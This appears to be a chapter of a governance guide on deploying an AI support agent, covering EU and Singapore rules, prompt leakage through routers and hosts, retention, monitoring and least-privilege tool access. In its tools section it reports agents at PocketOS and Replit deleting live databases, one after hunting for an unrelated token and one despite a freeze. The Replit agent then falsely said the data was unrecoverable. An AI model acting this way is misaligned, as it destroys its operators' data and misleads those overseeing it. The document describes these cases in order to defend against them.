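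The retailer could still come under Article 25 by changing the system's purpose. Suppose it buys a finished support system from a software company, and a manager starts using it to rate support staff for promotion. Evaluating employees is a high-risk use. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company legally becomes a system's provider if it changes the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The same applies if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one.

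The software company would then no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to help the retailer comply by giving it technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of its models, tools and other components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. This requirement partly closes the gaps that Neumann and Singh describe. But each agreement is between the provider and one supplier, so a fault that arises between two suppliers could still fall outside both agreements.

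A deployer of a high-risk system has several duties under Article 26:

- It must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- It must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose.
- It must monitor the system, and suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.
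- It must report serious incidents immediately, starting with the provider.
- It must tell workers before using such a system at their workplace.

The deployer must also keep logs. The Act does not require a named owner who can stop each action, though it comes close by requiring that overseers have authority.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

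Systems already in use before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. A company that relies on this exception should record every change to its workflow.

### Singapore's framework for agents

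Singapore's framework covers any organisation there that deploys agents, so it would apply to an ordinary refund desk, whereas Articles 25 and 26 would not. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out.

IMDA suggests that an organisation's senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams would build, test and monitor the agents, while security teams would set basic protections and look for weaknesses. Users would follow the rules and report faults. This division is reasonable, but making a team responsible is too vague when someone may need to stop a payment within minutes, so the retailer still has to choose a person.

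IMDA recommends that contracts with outside suppliers cover security, performance and data protection. It also advises checking whether a supplier's product offers controls such as separate identities for agents and logs of tool calls. If these are missing, the organisation should look for an alternative or limit what the agent can do, for instance by restricting its access to sensitive data.

IMDA has since updated the framework. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version separates the responsibilities of platform providers from those of companies that build systems or applications on the platform. It also recommends managing changes carefully so that small modifications do not grow into larger problems, as the host's filter did in the refund example.

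### Whether providers should require safeguards of deployers

Providers set their own conditions in their usage terms. A retailer that breaks them could lose access to the model, so the map should show who reads the terms and checks for changes.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants these terms to require more. In *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), it reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta as of August 2024. All six offered content filters, but only Microsoft reviewed requests from deployers to weaken its abuse monitoring. The companies had acceptable use rules, but outsiders could see little of how they enforced them. These terms may have changed since.

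The think tank wants providers to make deployers keep content filters on and give users a way to report problems to the provider as well as the deployer. Its main argument is that a deployer that has broken the provider's rules has no incentive to pass on complaints. Complaints about My AI, a Snapchat chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, went only to Snapchat. The provider is also in the best position to build safety tools for its model, and it can build them once for all its customers.

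There are several arguments against relying on providers in this way. Content filters would not stop a duplicate refund, and a provider usually cannot see whether a payment took place. A compulsory filter can also interfere with other components. Reports sent to the provider may disclose customers' personal data. A provider that publishes its model for anyone to download has little power to enforce its terms, and a deployer that dislikes strict terms can move to a competitor.

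Compulsory safeguards seem easiest to justify when they do not depend on the application. A way for users to report harmful output is useful for almost any chatbot, and a provider can check that it exists. Rules about who can receive a refund differ between businesses, and the retailer is better placed to write and enforce them. The provider could still reasonably ask for the name of the person responsible for those rules.

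### The retailer's responsibility table

The table below shows the original arrangement, in which the provider runs the model itself. The owner of each step is also responsible for checking what arrives from other steps, so that the handovers have owners too. A real version would give each owner's name, telephone number and deputy.

| Step | Who runs it | Owner at the retailer | What the owner can stop | What the owner checks on arrival |
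|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the prompt | Retailer's web team | Data protection manager | Submissions through the form | Card numbers and other data the workflow does not need |
| Adding data | Retailer, with tracking notes from the courier | Order systems manager | The agent's access to each source | Missing or outdated records |
| Generating text and tool calls | Provider | Support software manager | All requests to the model | Changes to the model or to the provider's terms |
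| Refunds | Payment company | Refunds manager | All refunds the agent requests | Order, amount, payment method and earlier refunds |
| Emails | Mail company | Customer support manager | All emails from the workflow | Recipient, and promises that no record supports |
| Public notices | Retailer's web team | Communications manager | Publication of any notice | Names or order details |
| Keeping records | Log storage company | Compliance manager | Deletion of records | Steps missing from a trace |

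Several employees may be able to stop refunds in an emergency, but only the refunds manager answers for the refund step. The customer support manager needs real authority over the emails, because the retailer may be liable for promises in them.

The retailer can test the map by taking the trace of one real ticket, such as the one about the lamp, and following it from the form to the refund. If the trace contains a step that is missing from the map, the map is wrong. Other signs of a bad map are easy to spot:

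- An outward action has no owner, or two people each think the other owns it.
- The owner is a team, a supplier or "the AI".
- The owner would have to ask an engineer to stop the action, and the engineer does not work at weekends.
- An arrow leads to the payment service but none leads back, so nobody would learn that it had refused a refund.
- The retailer pays a supplier whose product appears nowhere on the map.
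- The map is older than the latest change to the model, the tools or the order numbers.

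## Controlling which prompts are collected, where they go and how long they are kept

Every computer that receives a prompt on the retailer's map may keep a copy. The customer with the missing lamp chose to send her message only to the retailer, but other companies could now have it in storage. She has probably never heard of most of them, and the retailer may not know all of them either.

### Where copies remain

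Few workflows pass through every place in this table, but a company can easily add another place without noticing, for example by switching to a cheaper supplier.

| Place | Why it may hold a copy | Who sets how long the copy stays |
|---|---|---|
| Support form and ticket system | Staff need to read the ticket | Retailer |
| Gateway (a server that checks and records calls to models) | It forwards the whole prompt and may log it | Whoever runs the gateway |
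| Reseller | It passes the prompt on to a host | Reseller |
| Host | It runs the model | Host |
| Provider | It runs the model itself, or a host forwards prompts to it | Provider |
| Analytics and error-reporting tools | Developers send them failed requests, sometimes with the full text | The tool's supplier, within the retailer's settings |
| Shared link | An employee publishes a conversation to show it to a colleague | The employee, and any search engine that finds the page |

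A gateway makes oversight easier because every request passes through it, but an intruder who breaks into it gains a lot. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which the intruder could run commands on a server hosting LiteLLM, a common gateway. Such a server may hold the keys to a company's model accounts, the connection details for its databases and the settings that determine where each prompt goes.

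If an outside company runs the gateway, its staff can read the prompts too. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes an underground service that sold access to Claude for 5% to 15% of the official price by exploiting free credits on cloud accounts. Okta, the identity security company that investigated it, said the operator of such a service has "full visibility into prompts" because it has to forward them, which is equally true of an honest reseller.

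### The Dragos experiment

The most detailed evidence of what happens to prompts after they are sent comes from Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems. From July to November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, its chief research officer, sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. The prompts contained canaries, unique fake secrets planted so that any later use reveals where the data went. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three provider breaches and prompt theft. It also reports that companies ignored zero data retention settings, under which a provider promises not to store prompts or replies after it has answered.

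Each prompt carried a one-time web address, a fake login and a real key to an empty account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. Moore put each secret into only one request to one provider, so any use of a secret revealed which prompt had leaked and by which route. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of Ars Technica's report, he traced leaks to particular resellers by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watching which routes' secrets people used.

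The team also studied error messages and image downloads to work out which systems were behind each service. They mapped about 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system they could not identify.

Attackers used secrets that had passed through at least three hosting providers. In the worst case, they took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October and tried some of them within hours. They searched for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models, and added their own users so they could get back in later. In total, attackers made tens of thousands of calls to AWS with the test keys.

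Some of the stolen prompts had never reached a model, because the provider had rejected the requests first, so Moore inferred that someone was copying data as it entered the provider's systems. None of the three providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* adds that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, since the providers processed them alongside the fake ones.

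Several of the resellers operated through a marketplace for running models, whose standard logging features let them read and keep customers' prompts without breaking in. Moore concluded that some of them had passed the data to people who then used the test credentials.

The findings about privacy settings are harder to interpret. Between July and October, Moore sent requests containing planted web addresses to a Chinese AI laboratory's models, and the laboratory's systems opened the addresses from more than half of them. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention, so there is no sign that the settings helped. Some of these requests had gone to US hosts that resold the laboratory's models.

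A late visit to a planted address is stronger evidence that someone stored the prompt than an immediate visit, which could come from a server opening links automatically while it handles the request. Techno-Science describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after the team had sent it, and that several other devices opened afterwards, so someone must have kept it. Dragos also found one of its links in a company's internal chat in China.

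### How the hosts lost the data

Moore's team sent the prompts through OpenRouter, which gives developers a single connection to hundreds of models and forwards each request to a host. OpenRouter said its own systems had not been breached. It removed three hosts and notified customers who might be affected. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the individual connections to models) until they pass validation.

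Reports differ on whether anyone has named the three. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* states that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had done so. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, which draws on BleepingComputer and OpenRouter's statement, names Together AI, Phala and Novita. All three companies have published disclosures, and ENTER.CO summarises their explanations:

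- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, a site where developers store code. An outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- Phala said that an attacker had taken over a server that was processing requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
- Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself between 28 May and 11 November.

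Zero retention, properly applied, would have helped only in Together AI's case, where an outsider downloaded prompts from storage. It doesn't stop an intruder from reading requests as they arrive, as happened at Phala. At Novita, the prompts were passed to another company, whose own retention policy mattered because, according to Moore, a privacy flag binds only the first company that receives the prompts.

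### What the experiment cannot show

Dragos sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about leaks. However, OpenRouter's response and the hosts' disclosures support its main finding.

The experiment does not show how likely a typical prompt is to leak. Two hundred stolen keys in two million prompts is one in 10,000, but that figure comes from one breach, and a thief who copied a prompt without trying the key would go undetected. The results also depend on which routes the team chose. They are most relevant to companies that let a router pick the host, and much less relevant to a retailer that buys directly from a large provider. Techno-Science rightly cautions that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

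*Malicious LLM Routers*, by the security vendor Xcitium, describes a study in which another group of researchers tested 28 paid and 400 free routers. Seventeen of the 428, or 4%, accessed AWS keys that belonged to the researchers. Nine routers, eight of them free, inserted malicious tool calls into the model's output, which on a support desk could mean a refund that neither the customer nor the model had requested. The 4% mostly describes free routers because the sample included so few paid ones.

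### Three exposures and their causes

Prompts can also become public without any theft. 302.ai, a Hong Kong-based service that resells access to many models, left a storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud open to anyone who found it. The researchers who discovered it report in Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* that it held 17.6 million files. Most of the data was images, video and audio, but it also included more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, replies and timestamps. Some of the logs contained home addresses and dates of birth.

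Some of the logs came from a sex doll company's support chatbot. The company's customers would probably consider even having contacted it private, so removing card numbers from the logs would not have protected them. The researchers found the files on 2 August 2026 and told 302.ai on 11 August, but did not see the storage closed until 8 September. They have no evidence that anyone malicious downloaded the data.

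Codeway, the company behind the app Chat & Ask AI, misconfigured the app's database on Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps. As a result, an outsider could register as an authorised user and read other people's conversations. About 300 million messages were accessible this way.

In the third exposure, in July 2026, conversations that Claude users had shared by link turned up in search results, although no storage was misconfigured. A shared page needs no password, so a search engine can index it once its address appears somewhere public. People tend to treat the long, random address as if it were a password.

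Each cause needs its own check. The retailer could find an open storage area like 302.ai's by trying to open its files from outside without logging in. To find a fault like Codeway's, it would have to log in as one customer and request another customer's ticket. Neither check would reveal a shared link, because the page is supposed to open for everyone. The retailer can instead turn off link sharing in its employees' accounts and delete existing links.

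### How a court can override deletion

In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that these chats might contain evidence. The order covered consumer accounts and ordinary business traffic through OpenAI's programming interface, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers with zero retention.

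OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an order that the judge approved in October. The company returned to its usual deletion schedule, but it had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving chats from accounts that the publishers had flagged. The court later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

A retailer that told its customers in good faith that the provider deletes everything after 30 days would have been wrong for about four months. Axoflow, a software vendor, concludes that 30-day deletion is "a default, not a guarantee" and that only zero retention reliably keeps data out of a lawsuit. This is sound advice for a direct contract with a provider that honours the setting, but the Dragos findings suggest that zero retention is much less reliable when other companies also handle the prompt. The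 retailer's own logs can also become evidence.

### Collecting and sending less

Data that the retailer never collects cannot leak from any of these places, so limiting collection comes before choosing suppliers. It is also a legal duty if the retailer sells to people in the EU. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. The retailer therefore has to start from a purpose and justify each field against it. To decide on a refund for the lamp, it needs the price, the delivery status and any earlier refund, but not the customer's other purchases.

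The first control is to remove unnecessary fields from the form. If staff hardly ever use photographs for missing parcels, the form can stop asking for them. It can also warn the customer if she pastes in a card number, before she submits the form. A later filter would stop the number from reaching the provider but leave it in the ticket system.

The second control removes or replaces personal data and secrets before the harness sends the prompt. The table shows the lamp ticket before and after both steps.

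| Part of the ticket | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "My lamp never came. Please refund my card", followed by the full number | "My lamp never came. Please refund my card [CARD]" |
| Name and email address | Both in full | [CUSTOMER] |
| Order number | In full | [ORDER 1] |
| Home address | Street, house number and postcode | Left out |
| Purchases | Five years of orders | Desk lamp, $40, no earlier refund |
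| Payment method | Card type, last four digits and expiry date | "Original card, still valid" |
| Courier's notes | Free text that names a neighbour | "Two attempts, no delivery recorded" |
| Photograph | Her porch, with the house number visible | Left out |

The harness keeps a list of what each placeholder stands for. When the agent requests a refund for [ORDER 1], the harness replaces the placeholder with the real order number before it calls the payment service. It adds the customer's name to the email in the same way. The model can still decide on the refund without the provider learning who the customer is. The reduced ticket is still personal data for the retailer under the GDPR, because the list links it to her.

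Removing too much information also causes errors. If the neighbour had accepted the lamp, the summary of the courier's notes would have to include that fact, but not the neighbour's name. Without that fact, the agent might issue a refund for a lamp that had arrived.

Filters for secrets are also imperfect. Card numbers satisfy a checksum, a calculation on their digits that catches typing mistakes, so a filter can ignore most other long numbers. But about one random number in ten also passes. If the retailer used random 16-digit order numbers, a filter that relied on the checksum alone would hide about 1,000 of them a day across 10,000 tickets. The host's filter made this mistake in the previous section, which led to the wrong refund.

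Passwords are harder to detect because they can look like ordinary words. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in publicly posted Claude Code settings files. Claude Code had saved commands that developers approved with "Yes, and don't ask again", including any passwords in them. Two popular scanners missed most of those passwords because they look for known key formats and long random strings. They would probably also miss the password if a customer wrote "my password is bluelamp".

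The retailer should therefore keep its own credentials out of prompts. The agent doesn't need the payment service's key to request a refund, because the harness can hold the key and add it when it makes the call.

### Restricting the route

The third control is deciding which companies may receive the prompt. Moore advises running models on one's own servers where possible, and otherwise buying directly from a major provider. Companies that use a router should choose hosts by name instead of accepting its default pool, and avoid discount marketplaces.

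If the retailer ran its own model, it would avoid most of the outside copies, but the hardware is expensive and the retailer would be responsible for all the security. Its engineers could leave a storage area open as easily as 302.ai's did. For a support desk of this size, a direct contract with one provider is probably better.

If the retailer uses a router, it also needs to decide what happens when the chosen host is unavailable. A router that automatically switches to another host may send the ticket to a company the retailer never approved. The safer setting makes the request fail, and the harness then passes the ticket to an employee. This takes some staff time during an outage, but a customer waiting for a lamp can usually wait another hour.

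### Setting retention periods

The fourth control is to set a retention period for every copy, including those in logs and error reports. At 10,000 tickets a day, an intruder could take 300,000 tickets at once from a log that keeps prompts for 30 days, compared with 70,000 from a seven-day log. The GDPR's principle of storage limitation, also in Article 5, forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Other laws may set a minimum retention period. If the support system were high-risk under the EU AI Act, its deployer would generally have to keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

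The retailer should check separately whether a supplier trains models on prompts, stores them or forwards them. Axoflow finds that the paid business services of every major provider exclude training by contract, but this does not rule out storing or forwarding prompts. According to *Is OpenRouter safe?*, OpenRouter does not store the content of prompts by default, but it collects metadata (such as the time and size of a request) and may sort a small anonymous sample of prompts into categories. The host to which OpenRouter forwards a prompt may have different rules.

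### Binding suppliers by contract

The fifth control is to write these limits into contracts, which the GDPR requires. The retailer is normally the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the customer's data. A model provider, host or log storage company that handles the data on the retailer's behalf is a processor. A supplier that uses the prompts for its own purposes, such as training its models, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

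Article 28 requires a contract with each processor. Under it, the processor must:

- use the data only on the controller's documented instructions
- bind its staff to confidentiality and keep the data secure
- get written authorisation before it brings in another processor, and impose the same data protection duties on it
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- give the controller the information it needs to check compliance, and allow audits

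The authorisation can be general, but the processor must then announce any new company in advance so that the controller can object. A host that forwarded the lamp ticket to another company without authorisation would break this rule, even if it did so through a routing mistake. The first processor remains fully liable to the retailer for what the next one does. Sending the data outside the European Economic Area requires a further legal safeguard, such as the European Commission's standard contract clauses.

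A processor must also report a breach to the controller without undue delay, and the controller then usually has 72 hours to notify the authorities. But these deadlines depend on someone noticing the breach, and the three providers in the Dragos experiment had not. A contract allows the retailer to demand deletion or compensation afterwards, but does not help it detect a theft that the supplier has missed.

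### Testing with canaries

The retailer can look for such leaks itself. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, by the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026), describes a simple way to do this. He and a colleague planted files that appear to hold AWS credentials on a set of decoy servers. When a thief tries to use one of these credentials at AWS, this triggers an alert, and the decoy servers' records show the thief's network address and what else the thief did on those servers.

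For the support desk, an employee could create fake tickets, each with a unique email address, web address and AWS key. Each supplier and each privacy setting needs its own set, so that the retailer can trace a later alert to the supplier and setting involved. The tickets should go through the real workflow, but with refunds switched off and the mail server delivering only to test accounts. The retailer also has to exclude its own security tools, which may open the planted links while scanning for malware.

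*Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a test of xAI's coding tool, Grok Build. A researcher who publishes as cereblab planted a marked file in a code repository and told the tool not to open it. He then intercepted the tool's traffic and recovered the file, along with the repository's full history. In a test on a 12 GB repository, the tool sent about 192 KB to the model and 5.1 GB to a separate storage service. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads, because the setting only controlled training.

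The uploads stopped on 13 July 2026 because xAI had changed a setting on its own servers, while cereblab was still running the same version of the tool. A supplier could just as easily turn uploads on this way, so the retailer needs to repeat its canary tests on a schedule as well as when it updates its own software.

If no canary key is used, the retailer can conclude little unless it has planted many. If a thief tried only one in every 100 keys, the retailer would need about 300 canaries on that route for a 95% chance of seeing one used. The test also won't detect a supplier that breaks its promise by storing the prompts if nobody uses the secrets in them.

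### Privacy and monitoring

All these controls limit what outsiders can read, but some also limit what the retailer can check. Someone or something has to read the email to find out whether the agent promised a delivery date that no record supports. PromptMon, an open-source library described in Republic World's *Logging the AI*, records the user's prompt, the tools the model tried to use, and those tools' inputs and outputs. It sends these records to Splunk, which many security teams use to search logs. The team can then investigate the agent with familiar software, but everyone with access to the logs may be able to read customers' messages.

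There are several ways to monitor a workflow while storing less, or while showing it to fewer people.

| Method | What the retailer keeps | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Times, tools, order numbers and amounts | Two refunds for one lamp | It misses false promises in emails |
| Sampling | Full text of some tickets | Faults that occur often | It is slow to find rare faults |
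| Restricted access | Full text of all tickets, which few people may open | Almost any fault, once someone has a reason to look | A single leak can expose everything |
| Aggregate analysis | Descriptions of groups of similar tickets | New patterns across many tickets | It misses single incidents |

Metadata is more useful here than it would be for a chat product. Many of the worst faults on the support desk are wrong payments, and the retailer can detect most of those from the order, amount and time without reading what the customer wrote. However, metadata can itself be revealing. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) describes Whisper Leak, an attack that Microsoft devised, in which an eavesdropper could tell from the encrypted traffic between a user and a model whether the conversation was about a chosen topic. The success rate was above 98% for several companies' models. An order number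 plus a refund reason such as "wrong size" may similarly reveal a lot about a customer, so metadata needs a retention period too.

Sampling works well for common faults but can be slow to find rarer ones. If the retailer reads 1% of its tickets and a fault affects ten tickets a day, the fault will appear in the sample once every ten days on average. That delay may be acceptable for a clumsy phrase, but it is too long for a disclosure of someone's address.

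Restricting access mainly guards against curious employees. The retailer could require a second person to approve opening a ticket's full text, and could record the reason. If the files themselves were open to the internet, this would not prevent an exposure like 302.ai's unless the retailer had also encrypted them and stored the key elsewhere.

The best-known system for aggregate analysis is Anthropic's Clio, described by the company in December 2024. Claude summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. Claude then writes a title and description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private details before an analyst sees them. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

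Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines. The individual conversations looked harmless, and the network was visible only in the pattern across accounts. Authorised staff have to trace such a pattern back to particular accounts before they can act on it, so aggregate analysis does not entirely replace access to the original conversations.

Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. To protect privacy, Clio relies on the model leaving out personal details and on the minimum group size, but neither gives a mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025), by a team largely from Google, adds a guarantee based on differential privacy. In its basic form, differential privacy means that including or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most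 a factor of e^ε, where the designers choose ε. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and a smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate descriptions. The guarantee covers only the published result, so the original conversations still need protection while the software processes them.

The retailer could reasonably combine these methods. It might keep metadata for every ticket, but keep the reduced text only for the 100 tickets a day with refunds above $100 and for 1% of the other 9,900. That is 199 tickets a day, or just under 6,000 over a 30-day retention period, compared with 300,000 if it kept the text of every ticket. If complaints suggested a fault that the sample had missed, the retailer could collect more tickets of that kind for a week or two, with a fixed end date.

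## Limiting what tools and databases the workflow can use

Limiting the data a workflow collects does not stop it from deleting data, so the deployer also has to limit what the agent can do to the systems it connects to. If the retailer's agent holds a password that lets it delete the order database, it can still do so after card numbers are removed from the prompts.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its live database with Railway, a hosting company. Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

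PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this account:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It encountered a mismatch between credentials, the keys and passwords that software uses to log in.
2. To fix the mismatch, it set out to delete a volume, which is a virtual disk on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
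3. It searched for an API token, a kind of password that one program presents to another, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The API deleted the volume, which held the live database, without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds.
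5. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they went too.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is plausible, but a model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is also generated text and may not give the real cause.

Railway's version comes from its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

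| Question | Crane | Railway | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could the token do? | Everything, with no warning when PocketOS created it | Everything in the account | Agreed |
| Did the API ask for confirmation? | No | No, and the deletion was immediate, although the website allowed 48 hours to undo one | Agreed |
| Did Railway offer narrower tokens? | No | Yes, for one workspace, project or environment, but the choice was not obvious | Disputed |
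| What happened to the backups? | They went with the volume | They looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site copies | Partly disputed |
| Did the data come back? | Not at first, but yes by 27 April | Yes, all of it | Recovery agreed |

Early reports described the data as lost because Crane published his article about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover anything. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes his 27 April post, which says Railway's chief executive told him that Railway had recovered the data. Crane and Railway therefore both say that the data was recovered, though only Railway says explicitly that all of it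 was.

The dispute about tokens is partly about words. The three narrower scopes that Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, but not which types of operation it can perform. A token for one project could apparently still have deleted that project's volume. Crane seems to be wrong that Railway offered no limits, but right that he could not have created an ordinary token for domain changes alone. Railway also offers outside apps a login with more detailed permissions. After the incident, sungkhum asked in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether Railway would make changes, and another user replied that narrower keys would be welcome.

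### Why an instruction is only advice

PocketOS's agent had instructions against destructive actions. The rule it quoted afterwards banned irreversible commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The rule didn't cover volumes, so a model could have followed it exactly and still deleted one.

An incident at Replit, which sells a programming agent, shows that better wording would not have been enough. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent in July 2025 and had declared a freeze on all changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). His instructions had included "always show all proposed changes before implementing", as SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production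 Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports.

The agent also told him that he could not restore the database. He tried anyway and succeeded, as his posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) confirm. Someone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

An instruction in the prompt makes some outputs less likely, but the model may still produce them, and the instruction can't then block the resulting action. As Crane writes, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A permission is a check in the software that carries out the action. If the support workflow has read-only access to the retailer's database, the database rejects every deletion the workflow attempts, whatever the model outputs.

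Replit's fix replaced an instruction to the agent with a limit on which database it could use. Replit's apps had previously used one database for both testing and live data, according to *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, a post on the site of SaaStr, Lemkin's own company. Replit's *Development and production* explains that the agent's sessions now connect to a separate development database. An agent that ignores a freeze would then damage test data, unless someone has also given it access to the live database.

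Railway's API verified the token before deleting PocketOS's volume. This permission check did not prevent the deletion because the token allowed far more than its purpose required.

Instructions are still worth writing. If they include the rule against refunding delivered parcels, the retailer's agent will request fewer refunds that the payment service has to reject.

### Least privilege as a procedure

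Least privilege means giving each component only the access that its task needs. For the support workflow, the retailer can apply it in seven steps:

1. Give the workflow its own identity. It should log in to the order database under its own name, and not with an employee's account or the website's. The retailer can then tell which changes came from the workflow, and can cut off its access without closing the shop.
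2. Use credentials that expire. A token that lasts 15 minutes is useless to an agent that finds it in a file the next day. Abdelwahab says that Railway's own connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk and asks the user which projects to include.
3. Let the workflow read a copy of the database. It then cannot change the original. The copy may be a minute or two old, so the payment service must still check the live record for an earlier refund.
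4. Restrict the rows and fields. The database should return only the orders of the customer on the current ticket, and only fields such as the item, price and delivery status. The harness has to supply the customer's identity, because an agent that could choose it could read anyone's orders.
5. Cap the money and the number of actions.
6. Require confirmation for destructive calls through a channel that the agent can't use. Crane suggests a text message or an email. A box that says "confirm" in the same request is no obstacle, since the agent can fill it in. The support workflow needs no destructive calls, so the retailer can simply leave them out.
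7. Keep backups in a separate account, under credentials that the workflow does not have, and practise restoring them.

The cap in the fifth step has to be low enough to stop a fault quickly. A fault that paid every refund twice would double the average rate from about $3,300 an hour to about $6,700. With a cap of $5,000 an hour, the payment service would stop after 45 minutes, having paid about $2,500 in duplicates. With a daily cap of $100,000, it would stop after 15 hours, having paid $50,000 in duplicates. Real refunds bunch together at busy times, so the retailer would need to check its busiest hours before setting the cap. Reaching the cap should also suspend refunds until the refunds manager restarts them, or the duplicate payments will resume an hour later.

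Railway chose a delay instead of the confirmation that Crane wanted. Its API now waits 48 hours before a deletion becomes permanent, as its website already did. This helps even when a person asked to confirm the deletion would have made the same mistake as the agent, but someone still has to notice the mistake in that time.

The last step matters whether a person or an AI agent deletes the data. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a reality show, The Challenge Sverige. Its sources said the agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the broadcaster, TV4, first said it knew nothing of any AI involvement,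 then that no agent had acted independently, and finally that the cause was human error at the production company "and not AI".

The case is therefore weak evidence about agents. But TV4 itself says the backup failed, which is why the loss was so serious. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

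A supplier's emergency copies are a poor substitute for the retailer's own backups. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad, a customer with no backup of its own, had read Railway's post and asked the company, as a favour, to search its off-site copies for another deleted database.

### Rules on individual tool calls

Database permissions are often too coarse to limit refunds by amount. A workflow with permission to issue a $40 refund can also issue one for $4,000. To allow the first and block the second, software has to check the amount in each tool call against rules, which can be written in a policy language.

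Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe one such language. Each rule names a tool, states whether it allows or forbids the call, and lists conditions on the arguments, which are the details such as the amount or the recipient. Progent sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call in four steps:

1. It selects the rules for the tool in the call.
2. It tests the rules that forbid. If the conditions of any of them hold, it blocks the call.
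3. It tests the rules that allow. If the conditions of any of them hold, it passes the call on unchanged.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

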